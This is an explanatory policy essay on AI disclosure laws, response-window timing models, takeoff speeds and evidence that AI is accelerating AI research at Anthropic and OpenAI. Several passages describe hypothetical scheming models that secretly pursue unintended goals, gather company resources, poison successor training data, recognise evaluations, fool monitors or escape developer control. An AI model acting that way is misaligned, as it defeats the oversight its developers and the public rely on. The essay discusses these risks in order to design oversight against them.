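The checklist is also very demanding, because MIRI counts a response as adequate only if it helps stop the development of superintelligence. If an AI-assisted outbreak led every country to screen orders for synthetic DNA, MIRI would see a failed warning shot, but someone mainly worried about biological weapons would see a great success. Much of the disagreement about whether warnings work therefore comes from disagreement about which catastrophe they should prevent.

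MIRI wants governments to be able to halt AI development. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its research compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in three of them. In the fourth, humanity builds an "off switch," meaning the ability to monitor and restrict AI development, and then probably uses it to impose a long halt. For this, governments would need to know who is training large models and where, which a published safety plan may not reveal.

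*Warning Shots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a more hopeful view of smaller warnings. It says that concern about AI has grown very quickly since the start of 2026 and that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack may be enough to build support for stopping. On this view, the main problem is that people aren't paying attention, and disclosure can help with that.

### Reports without standards

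Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) makes an argument that doesn't depend on sudden jumps or deceptive models. In its November 2025 memo on SB 53, ARI complains that a company could find a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use, report it properly, and have no legal duty to reduce it. A company could also write in its framework that it does essentially nothing about such risks because it considers them unimportant. If it had promised more, it could drop the promise by publishing a new version of the framework.

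ARI called SB 53 a good first step but objected to making it the national standard. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can fix an outdated law, but Congress may take years even when everyone agrees on the change. ARI therefore thinks a federal law should let an agency set safety standards and update which companies and incidents the law covers. It also wants outside verification, and emergency powers for federal experts. The FRONTIER Act as introduced covers much of this list with compliance audits, minimum requirements for frameworks and a power to suspend a model.

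*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points to similar weaknesses in rules on training data, including another California law, which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of what they trained on. A novelist may learn from such a summary that the data included books, but not whether it included hers. She would need at least some way to search the data to find out. The paper also found that outsiders have great difficulty checking the summaries and that a company can comply without changing its behavior. These findings don't show that safety reports fail in the same way, but someone reading a general description of a company's hacking tests would have much the same problem as the novelist.

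### When a weak law blocks a strong one

*The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), from the research group AI Now, warns that a federal transparency law could be as harmful as no regulation if it also stopped states from passing stricter rules. Such a law would make companies look responsible without regulating their conduct. This political argument holds even if AI progress is slow.

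Their example is facial recognition. Around 2019, campaigners wanted to ban police from using it, and several technology companies began to say they supported regulation. Washington State then passed a law, with Microsoft's support, that made audits optional and did not ban police use. This shows that a company may prefer a weak law to a strong one, though the ban might have failed anyway.

Brennan and colleagues call disclosure necessary and urgent, but they too object to disclosure alone. They also want bans on the worst uses of AI, testing before release, limits on the personal data that companies collect, and tougher antitrust enforcement. Most of these measures concern schools, jobs and hospitals more than catastrophes.

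The same dispute returned in late 2026 over a leaked federal bill that Anthropic was reportedly showing to lawmakers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, describes it as similar to the FRONTIER Act, but with more transparency, weaker enforcement and a broader override of state laws. He doubts that it would make anyone safer than no new law would. The draft includes auditors, so it is not strictly disclosure-only, but he objects to a similar trade. Mowshowitz quotes Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote the radical optionality proposal and thinks the bill is reasonable but weaker than it should be. The draft also weakens the emergency shutdown power, which Bullock says might make sense to someone who worries that a president would abuse it against a company he dislikes.

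Short timelines make such trades riskier. Keith reports that Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to a proposed three-year override of state laws by saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Fiefia was defending the states' freedom to act, and his own bill is a disclosure bill.

### What weak rules can still do

In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Michael Dickens (2026) shares MIRI's goal of an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe. He doubts that weak rules would directly prevent many deaths, but he supports them, mainly because they could prepare the way for stronger ones. He has mixed views on the measures closest to disclosure.

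| Measure | How it could help | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | Outsiders can press companies to improve them | Most leading companies already publish them, and a legal duty to follow them may encourage weaker promises |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Policymakers see the danger, and later laws can use the results as triggers for a shutdown | Models may recognize the tests, and finding a danger does not remove it |
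| Incident reports | Policymakers and the public learn about alarming events | There may be no incident, nobody may detect it, or it may come too late |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees can expose dangerous behavior, which may build support for strong rules | The effect on the risk of extinction is probably small |
| Advance notice of large training runs | A government needs it before it can restrict training | Dickens can't see what it would achieve on its own |

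Dickens's best argument for disclosure is that it can reveal warning shots. An AI system might do something frightening enough to make governments pause development, but they can only respond if they hear about it. Published tests and protected whistleblowers make that more likely. Stricter laws also depend on disclosure, since officials can't enforce a limit on dangerous capabilities without knowing what models can do.

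He also lists four downsides of weak rules. Campaigners might spend time on them instead of on stronger rules, and politicians might decide that the problem is solved. Slower technological progress would delay some benefits, though he thinks the lower risk of extinction easily justifies the delay. Laws could also get in the way of more sensible rules that companies might set for themselves, but he doubts that companies would do the right thing on their own. He finds the evidence on whether weak laws lead to strong ones inconclusive. But he thinks supporting SB 53 or RAISE had little downside because neither was competing with a stronger bill. His reason for supporting SB 53 would not apply to a federal disclosure rule that overrode stricter state laws, because that rule would compete with them directly.

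## The view that disclosure is needed most when progress is fast

Unlike the skeptics, some people who expect very fast progress think speed makes disclosure laws more important, because the fastest progress will probably happen inside AI companies, where outsiders can't see it.

When a company releases a model, customers, academics and rivals soon find out what it can do, whether or not the law requires disclosure. If the company keeps the model in-house and uses it to automate its own research, they learn only what the company chooses to tell them. Suppose a company releases each model six months after it starts using it internally. If automated research makes progress four times as fast, the public will be behind by what would ordinarily be two years of progress. A summary sent to a regulator every three months would cover a year's worth.

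Fast internal progress increases how much a disclosure law can reveal, but it also reduces the chance that anyone can use the information in time. The view that disclosure is needed most when progress is fast therefore need not contradict the simple thesis that disclosure laws do least when dangerous capabilities arrive suddenly. The table combines the two effects using invented numbers.

| Situation | Outsiders learn of a danger without the law | They learn of it with the law | If they learn of it, someone stops it in time | Catastrophes the law prevents, per 100 dangers |
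|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress in public | 80% | 95% | 60% | 9 |
| Fast progress inside a company | 5% | 70% | 10% | 6.5 |
| Fast progress inside a company, and an official can halt a model within days | 5% | 70% | 50% | 32.5 |

When fast progress happens inside a company, outsiders learn far more from the law than they do under slow progress. The law still prevents fewer catastrophes, because outsiders usually learn of the danger too late to act. Giving an official the power to halt a model makes the law five times as valuable. That power would do little by itself, because without the law the official would hear of only five in 100 dangers and stop two or three of them. The view is therefore a good argument for combining disclosure with the authority to act, and a weaker argument for a law that only requires disclosure.

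### Why the most dangerous progress may stay inside companies

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), written mostly by staff at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argues that AI companies have a strong reason to automate their own researchers, who are their scarcest and most valuable workers. The first company to do this can build better models sooner and use them to speed up its research again, which would put the leader further ahead. Stix and colleagues expect leading companies to release less as this happens, and some models might never leave the company.

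That forecast may be too strong, because a company that holds back its best model gives up the revenue from selling it. But the argument only requires companies to use models internally before releasing them, which they already do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's account of its Mythos Preview model. According to that account, Anthropic's staff used the model widely during the later stages of its development and became about four times as productive on average. Before that wide use began, the company set aside 24 hours to test whether the model would misbehave. Outsiders know this because Anthropic chose to publish it.

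Stix and colleagues worry about two outcomes. One is that a company unknowingly does AI research with a scheming model, meaning one that secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. The model could gain access to more and more of the company's resources. Charnock and colleagues add that it could distort safety research or poison the data used to train its successor.

In the other outcome, a company gains enormous power before the public or the government notices. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, ranks this danger second only to losing control of AI. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says it would be much better if AI companies automated other people's jobs first and "saved their own job for last." Current American laws are badly suited to this danger because they define catastrophe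 by deaths or property damage, and a company could become dangerously powerful without causing either.

Stix and colleagues recommend that companies write a report on each highly advanced model before using it internally, and share the report with selected staff and government agencies. They also want companies and governments to prepare joint emergency plans. They address these recommendations to companies, which might share the information in return for energy supplies or help with security.

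### Reporting a capability when it first appears

Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, who later drafted the 2025 bill with a three-year learning period, disagreed about SB 1047. Shortly after Newsom vetoed it, they published four measures that they both supported, in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024):

- A company would tell the public when it first observes that a model has a major new capability, as measured by the company's own safety plan.
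- It would publish the goals and principles that it trains its models to follow.
- It would publish its safety cases, which are its arguments for why its models won't cause a catastrophe. It could remove sensitive details, and no regulator would have to approve the arguments.
- Employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks would have legal protection.

The first measure changes what triggers a company's duty to disclose. Under release-triggered disclosure, the company reports when it offers a model to outsiders. Under capability-triggered disclosure, it reports when it finds that a model can do something important, even if no outsider will ever use it.

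Suppose a company discovers on January 10 that a new model can do most of its engineers' research work. It uses the model internally until July 1, then releases it. If the law required a report only at release, the report would arrive 172 days after the discovery, or never if the company kept the model internal. A quarterly summary due on March 31 would arrive after 80 days and might not mention the capability. A rule requiring a report within 72 hours of discovering such a capability would make the report due by January 13.

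Ball and Kokotajlo did not set a deadline, and their measure relies heavily on the company's own safety thresholds and testing. A company with vague thresholds might rarely have to report, and one that doesn't test a model won't observe what it can do. Ball and Kokotajlo would also allow the federal AI Safety Institute to announce a capability without naming the company. This could make companies more willing to report, but customers and employees can't pressure a company they can't identify.

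### What outsiders would need to know about internal use

SB 53 requires summaries of the risks a company has assessed from internal use, but it says little about what they should contain. Charnock and colleagues try to fill this gap with a list of questions in four categories:

- **Capabilities:** How do the company's internal models differ from its public ones? How well do they do on tests of AI research, and how much of the company's computing power do they use?
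- **Usage:** What work do they do, and for how long do they run without human direction? What share of changes to the company's training process does a human expert review?
- **Safety measures:** How does the company monitor the models, and has it tested whether they can fool the monitors?
- **Governance:** Which uses does the company forbid, who has access, and what will it do if a model behaves worryingly?

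The question about human review is especially useful. If the share of changes that experts check fell from 90 percent to 20 percent in three months, outsiders would learn that AI was doing more of the work of building AI, even if no model had failed a test or hurt anyone.

The questions also cover released models, because a company may give the same model far more access and freedom internally. A rule limited to unreleased models would stop applying to a model once it was released, even if the company kept using it to train its successor.

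Charnock and colleagues want companies to report whenever internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. Scheduled reports are easier to enforce, but reports prompted by a change are more informative. They acknowledge that companies would have to notice the changes themselves, and that frequent changes might lead to rushed or inaccurate reports. One possible trigger is any change that invalidates the company's published safety case.

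They also acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to check the answers, but they think companies have only weak incentives to mislead. That seems optimistic. A false report can embarrass a company only if someone discovers the truth, and their own paper lists good reasons for a company to withhold information, including competitors, bad publicity and regulators who might dislike what they learn.

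A recent experiment shows how hard it is for outsiders to get information from AI companies, even when the companies cooperate. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models. One of METR's evaluators describes the process in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*. METR had to show that each question was clearly relevant to the risk of models acting against their developers, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of the evaluator compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and companies could redact them. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss everything the companies had shared.

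Any law that relies on a list of questions has this weakness, because someone has to write the questions before knowing which facts will matter. Still, the questions Charnock and colleagues propose would reveal much more than SB 53 requires.

### What the law would have to contain

On this view, a useful disclosure law must apply based on a model's capabilities, set deadlines in days, cover training and internal use, and get the information to people who can act on it. Current and proposed laws meet some of these requirements.

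| What the view requires | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| A report when a dangerous capability first appears | Public report at release, and a summary of internal risks every three months by default | Public report at release, and a summary of internal risks normally every three months |
| Deadlines measured in days | 15 days for critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | 72 hours for critical safety incidents |
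| Coverage of training and internal use | Summaries of whatever internal risks the company has assessed | Similar summaries, plus audits of large developers |
| A reader who can act | A disaster agency that can't halt a model | Commerce Department officials, with a power to suspend a model, including its internal use |

Both texts already set short deadlines for reporting incidents. The main gap is that months can pass before a company discloses a dangerous capability it has found, if nothing has yet gone wrong. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers part of what is missing because, according to Charnock and colleagues, it requires reports to describe a model's use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models.

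Revenue thresholds leave another gap. A lab that raises billions from investors and uses its models only internally could earn too little to fall under SB 53's heaviest duties. According to a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the FRONTIER Act ties coverage to spending on AI research. That test fits this threat model better, but the bill's audits also depend on revenue, so a lab that sells nothing would still avoid them.

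ARI's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* criticizes the bill for lacking whistleblower protection. Such protection matters more when no customer can see the model.

Slow reporting could also weaken the bill's emergency power, which would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a developer can demand a fast hearing at which the Secretary of Commerce must justify the emergency order. An official who heard about a model only once a quarter might have little evidence to present there.

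The revised bill reportedly includes duties on recursive self-improvement, the kind of progress that people who hold this view worry about most. The bill's text has not been published, so it is unclear whether companies would have to report within days or what they would have to reveal.

### Rivals, thieves and reluctance to look

Disclosure could make an AI race worse. A report might reveal a useful method. It might also show that a company has pulled ahead, which could push its rivals to automate their own research with less care.

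Companies' methods are fairly easy to protect. Ball and Kokotajlo would have companies announce only that a model had reached a capability, not how they achieved it. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing some details after a delay and giving rough figures for the computing power used for internal research.

Alarming rivals is harder to avoid, because the news itself is alarming. If a company had just automated most of its research, Congress would badly need to know, but a competitor might respond by speeding up. Charnock and colleagues would send the most provocative figures only to regulators or trusted outsiders, under confidentiality agreements. This works best if those regulators can act without the legislature, which wouldn't see the figures.

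Disclosure might also help thieves, or a misaligned model, get around a company's defenses. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between how a company trains a model to behave, which it can usually describe safely, and the specific systems that catch misbehavior. Trusted experts should see details of those systems in private. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems found several new vulnerabilities, which suggests that private access can improve security.

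A reporting duty could also discourage companies from looking for problems, since they would have to disclose what they found. Reporting privately to a regulator reduces the embarrassment, but the regulator may still object to the findings. A law could address this more directly by requiring every company to run certain tests.

### Plan A and the need for a slowdown

The AI Futures Project takes the case for transparency much further in *AI 2040 Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario describing what the group thinks governments should do. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as saying AI companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights."

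A supplement, *AI 2040 transparency plan*, explains how this would work. Companies would train new models only in research data centers, where American and Chinese auditors would monitor them. Anyone could see almost all the code and experiments, and could pay to run their own. The centers would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second, so copying out a ten-terabyte set of model weights would take nearly four months. Separate data centers would serve customers, and most of their conversations would stay private.

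Proponents of this view considered showing the research only to government auditors, but they worry that a small group of officials would depend on the regulated companies' employees for technical advice. If the research is public, independent scientists can challenge a company's safety case.

They also think publication would reduce the incentive to race. For example, many researchers value being able to read a model's reasoning in ordinary language, but each company has a reason to explore faster designs that would make the reasoning unreadable. If every rival could immediately copy such a design, a company would gain little from developing it.

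The drawback is that algorithms would leak to secret projects. The paper's rough guess is that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under its plan, compared with 47 percent if only auditors and on-site researchers could see it. Its authors say they are not security experts and invite better estimates. If the guesses are roughly right, nearly half of algorithmic progress would leak even if access were limited to auditors and on-site researchers.

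Plan A makes sense only with an agreement to slow down. If companies published everything while they kept racing, they would give each other better methods to race with. The plan's main protection against leaks is to limit the discovery of powerful new algorithms, which requires governments to be able to restrict research and to know where the chips are. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, reports an estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing AI chips.

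Commenters on the scenario have also argued that new methods might make existing, freely downloadable models dangerous, and that the first company to use a discovery might still benefit from it. Publishing an algorithm is irreversible, whereas Congress can repeal a reporting rule.

If the agreement collapsed, the race could resume faster than before, because countries would have kept building data centers. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo guessed that a hundred times as much computing power would make AI research about ten times as fast. Plan A would therefore put kill switches in the new data centers, or place American data centers in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival country could easily seize them.

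The authors give something like Plan A only a 5 to 20 percent chance. METR's evaluator likes the idea of total transparency but calls it "a very tall order," because it would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets and much of America's lead over China. The evaluator expects a more limited system based on outside audits.

Kokotajlo now regrets that nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China. He would prefer the United States to regulate its own companies first, which he thinks would make a deal more likely. The scenario does include an American transparency law in 2027, and he told Lawfare that such a law matters but leaves the companies in a race.

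## How much time there is between a disclosure and the danger it reveals

Supporters and skeptics of disclosure laws disagree largely about whether anyone will have time to act on what a company reveals. A simple model of the response window and the response lag shows what each side must assume.

### The timing model

Suppose a dangerous ability doubles at regular intervals. Testers first notice it at some low level, and it can cause a catastrophe once it is k times stronger. The number of doublings in between is the base-2 logarithm of k, written log2(k). If k is 8, there are three doublings, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If each doubling takes T months, then

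response window = T × log2(k)

and disclosure can prevent the catastrophe only if

detection + reporting + assessment + action < T × log2(k).

The table below uses an invented value of 16 for k, so the danger is four doublings away when testers first notice it. The first three doubling times are roughly those researchers have measured for AI's ability to do software tasks, and the last is hypothetical. Each column on the right subtracts one delay from the window.

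| Doubling time | Response window | Left after a 15-day report | Left after a three-month wait for a summary | Left after a year of lawmaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 28 months | 27.5 months | 25 months | 16 months |
| 4 months | 16 months | 15.5 months | 13 months | 4 months |
| 89 days | About 12 months | About 11 months | About 9 months | None (9 days too late) |
| 1 month | 4 months | 3.5 months | 1 month | None (8 months too late) |

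Suppose testers take two months to notice the sign, the company's next summary comes three months later, officials take a month to understand it, and the legislature takes a year to pass a law. The total lag is 18 months. If the ability doubles every seven months, the law passes ten months before the danger arrives. If it doubles every four months, the law passes two months after the danger arrives, even though the government received the summary 11 months before it.

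If the company reports within 15 days and an official can suspend the model two weeks after understanding the problem, the lag falls to about four months. That fits easily within the first three windows but takes up all of the last one.

Shorter reporting deadlines save much less time. Moving from California's 15 days to the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours cuts 12 days from an 18-month lag, most of which comes from detecting the danger and passing a law.

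Better tests help too, but they can't easily make up for faster progress. If testers learn to notice a danger at half the previous level, they gain only one doubling time of warning. If the doubling time halves, testers who used to notice the danger at 1/16 of the catastrophic level have to notice it at 1/256 to get the same warning. To leave room for an 18-month lag, they would have to notice it at about 1/6 of the catastrophic level if the ability doubles every seven months, about 1/23 if it doubles every four months, and about 1/262,000 if it doubles every month. It is hard to imagine a test that could recognize a danger that early.

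### What a sudden jump does to the window

The formula assumes smooth growth. If a new training method multiplies the ability by j overnight, the time left is T × log2(k/j). With k at 16 and a four-month doubling time, an eightfold jump just after the first sign cuts the time left from 16 months to four. A sixteenfold jump cuts it to zero, so no reporting deadline is short enough.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview model may have been a jump of this kind. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that the model's gain on a general index of AI ability was equivalent to about 2.9 doublings in task length over its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. If a dangerous ability had grown at the same rate, and testers had first noticed it in Opus 4.6, about 1.1 of the four doublings would have remained after Mythos Preview. If those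 took four months per doubling, the whole window would have lasted less than seven months instead of 16.

But the size of the jump is uncertain. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI progress, points out that Mythos was not far off the trend on a broad index of AI abilities. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, published in May 2026, Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, called Mythos "just a single data point". He thought the jump might be due to an unusually large increase in training computation, which Anthropic might not be able to repeat.

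### Fast and slow takeoff

The window could be shorter than the formula suggests if progress comes in jumps or if each doubling takes less time than the one before. People who expect a fast takeoff have long predicted the latter.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky gave two reasons to expect a fast takeoff. The first is that an AI that improves its own design becomes better at improving it, so each gain could bring the next one sooner. The second comes from evolution. Only humans build rockets, although human brains have much the same structure as chimpanzee brains and differ mainly in size, so a fairly small change in design might bring an enormous change in ability.

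Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, disagreed in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already have changed the economy. He thought the comparison with chimpanzees was misleading because evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas AI companies work hard to make every model useful.

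Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now takes more than 20 years to double, and a four-year doubling would mean growth of about 19 percent a year. His slow takeoff therefore comes with an unmistakable economic warning.

Even a slow takeoff could be too fast for a legislature. Lawmakers who started on a strong AI law at the beginning of the one-year doubling might finish it only after the world economy had doubled. A dangerous model could also appear well before then, since slow takeoff is defined by economic output and a model could help someone make a weapon without transforming the economy.

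Tom Davidson estimated how long takeoff would last in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He modeled how spending on chips, better algorithms and AI's own contribution to research would drive progress. He defined takeoff as starting when AI can readily do 20 percent of the cognitive work in the economy and ending when it can do all of it. He gave takeoff about a 50 percent chance of taking less than three years and about a 25 percent chance of taking less than one. An 18-month lag would be shorter than a three-year takeoff but longer than a one-year takeoff.

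The research group Forethought later asked whether better software could produce an explosion without any more chips. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson focus on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. If AI does all the research, progress keeps speeding up when r is above 1. When r is below 1, the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them, and progress slows.

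In the simplest version of this model, an r of 1.5 makes each doubling take about four-fifths as long as the last. If the first doubling takes four months, the first four take 4 + 3.2 + 2.6 + 2 months, or just under 12 months, instead of the 16 they would take at a constant pace. Even an unlimited number of doublings would take only 20 months. In reality, a shortage of chips or some other limit would stop the process first, though how soon is disputed.

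In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden guessed that a software intelligence explosion would have about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten.

"The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement" works through a series of simple models of how AI may speed up AI research. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's nine authors complain that people define "recursive self-improvement" in very different ways. A company that says it has not reached recursive self-improvement may therefore mean only that humans still take part. For a disclosure law, it is more useful to know whether T is shrinking, which can happen long before humans leave the process.

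### How well task length measures danger

The doubling times in the table come from METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR's researchers timed human experts on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and worked out the task length at which each model would succeed half the time. At the time, the best models had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

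Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions a possible four-month doubling time in 2024. In January 2026, METR revised its set of tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had covered (METR, 2026). Most estimates stayed within their old margins of error, but the new doubling time since 2024 was 89 days.

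METR is also running out of hard tasks. It warns on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings. The response window in the worked example is only four doublings, so officials could hardly tell from such an uncertain measurement whether the window had just opened or was about to close.

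A longer time horizon also doesn't necessarily mean more danger. One model might help a novice past a crucial step in growing a pathogen with a short answer, while another might spend ten hours on harmless accounting software. METR's original tasks all involved software or research, and AI abilities vary greatly between fields.

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists ways in which the tasks differ from real work, most of which METR acknowledges. A computer can score every answer, the model doesn't have to deal with other agents, resources are rarely tight, and mistakes usually have minor consequences. A model trying to escape its developer's control would face people trying to stop it, and one mistake could expose it. Its time horizon may therefore overstate how close it is to succeeding.

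For other dangers, the horizon may understate the risk, because a criminal who can attack a thousand companies doesn't need to succeed half the time. Marcus objects that a 50 percent success rate isn't reliable performance, which is a good objection when judging whether AI can replace an engineer, but not when judging the risk from such attacks.

Each danger would therefore need its own measure, with its own doubling time and k. Until those measures exist, the time horizon is best read as evidence of how quickly general ability is growing, and it can't be used to tell how close any particular catastrophe is.

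The research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which shows a similar pace. According to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch finds that the best models have improved by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, notes that among the models METR tested, a gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling of the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. On that conversion, task length doubles roughly every 4.3 months by Epoch's figure and every 3.7 months by OpenAI's. With k at 16, the window would be 15 to 17 months.

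### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

In 2026 the best evidence on takeoff began to come from inside AI companies. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI." As METR's Ajeya Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI's help is a plausible cause.

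In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was low. METR (2026) found in a May review that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The report relied partly on a small staff survey and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. In August, Anthropic still said that its models had not reached the threshold for automated research, according to Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Anthropic then gave METR 11 weeks inside the company to investigate.

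*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes at length from findings that METR published on November 5. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

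Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The company thus went from "not reached" to "met" in about three months, the normal interval between the confidential summaries that SB 53 requires.

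If a dangerous ability that had been doubling every four months starts growing 1.9 times as fast, and k is 16, the response window shrinks from 16 months to a little over eight. With METR's wider range, it is between five and 12 months. A year of lawmaking would use up the whole window in nearly every case.

Outsiders could not have seen most of this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the speedup involves three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with an earlier model, and that METR's estimate was higher because it included the unreleased models.

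Even an investigation with good access takes time. METR started on August 12 and published 85 days later. At METR's 89-day doubling time, the models' time horizon could almost double in that time.

### Why the pace doubled

If AI's own work caused the acceleration, each better model could speed up development of the next, and the window could keep shrinking. If a temporary burst of spending or a company catching up with its rivals caused it, the pace should level off.

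METR thinks the use of AI in research is now the main cause of the speedup, and estimates that it accounts for roughly 80 percent. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not responsible, but says other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Naam is more skeptical. He notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with the leading models, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis leaves open how much AI contributed.

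Readers can't settle this from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would give other companies a roadmap for going faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgment on the most important number in the debate.

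The public baseline may also make the result look stronger than it is. METR acknowledged that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

Surveys of staff are even less reliable. In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. In July, METR (2026) had used the amount of code Anthropic produces to estimate how much AI was helping its researchers. Some versions of the calculation suggested that researchers were more than twice as productive, but METR explained that AI may write longer code for the same job, or code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

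A large speedup for each researcher can also mean a much smaller speedup for the company. Suppose half the time in a project goes to people's work and half to waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the people 12 times as fast, the project takes 54 percent as long as before, so research is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if people's work took no time at all, the pace would only double, because the experiments would take as long as before.

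This is the main argument against an explosion, and OpenAI accepts a version of it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the company expects that hard-to-automate tasks could limit progress as they take up more of researchers' time, and that computing power could become a tighter limit too. METR looked for such bottlenecks at Anthropic and saw no evidence of any that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in the conclusion.

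### Evidence that automation is slower in practice

OpenAI has published more detailed figures than Anthropic on what its agents can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on those that would take four to eight. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at a 23 percent success rate more than doubled in seven months, although staff may also have changed which tasks they assigned.

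The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing the software that serves models to users. OpenAI's researchers said people came up with most of the key ideas behind the company's recent models, though one researcher who works on the first stage of training said an agent had suggested important ones.

Naam reaches a much more skeptical conclusion by requiring 80 percent reliability. He estimates that AI can meet that standard on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Forecasts that convert index scores into METR's time horizons give figures 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He attributes the gap to benchmarks, which favor tidy tasks that a computer can grade.

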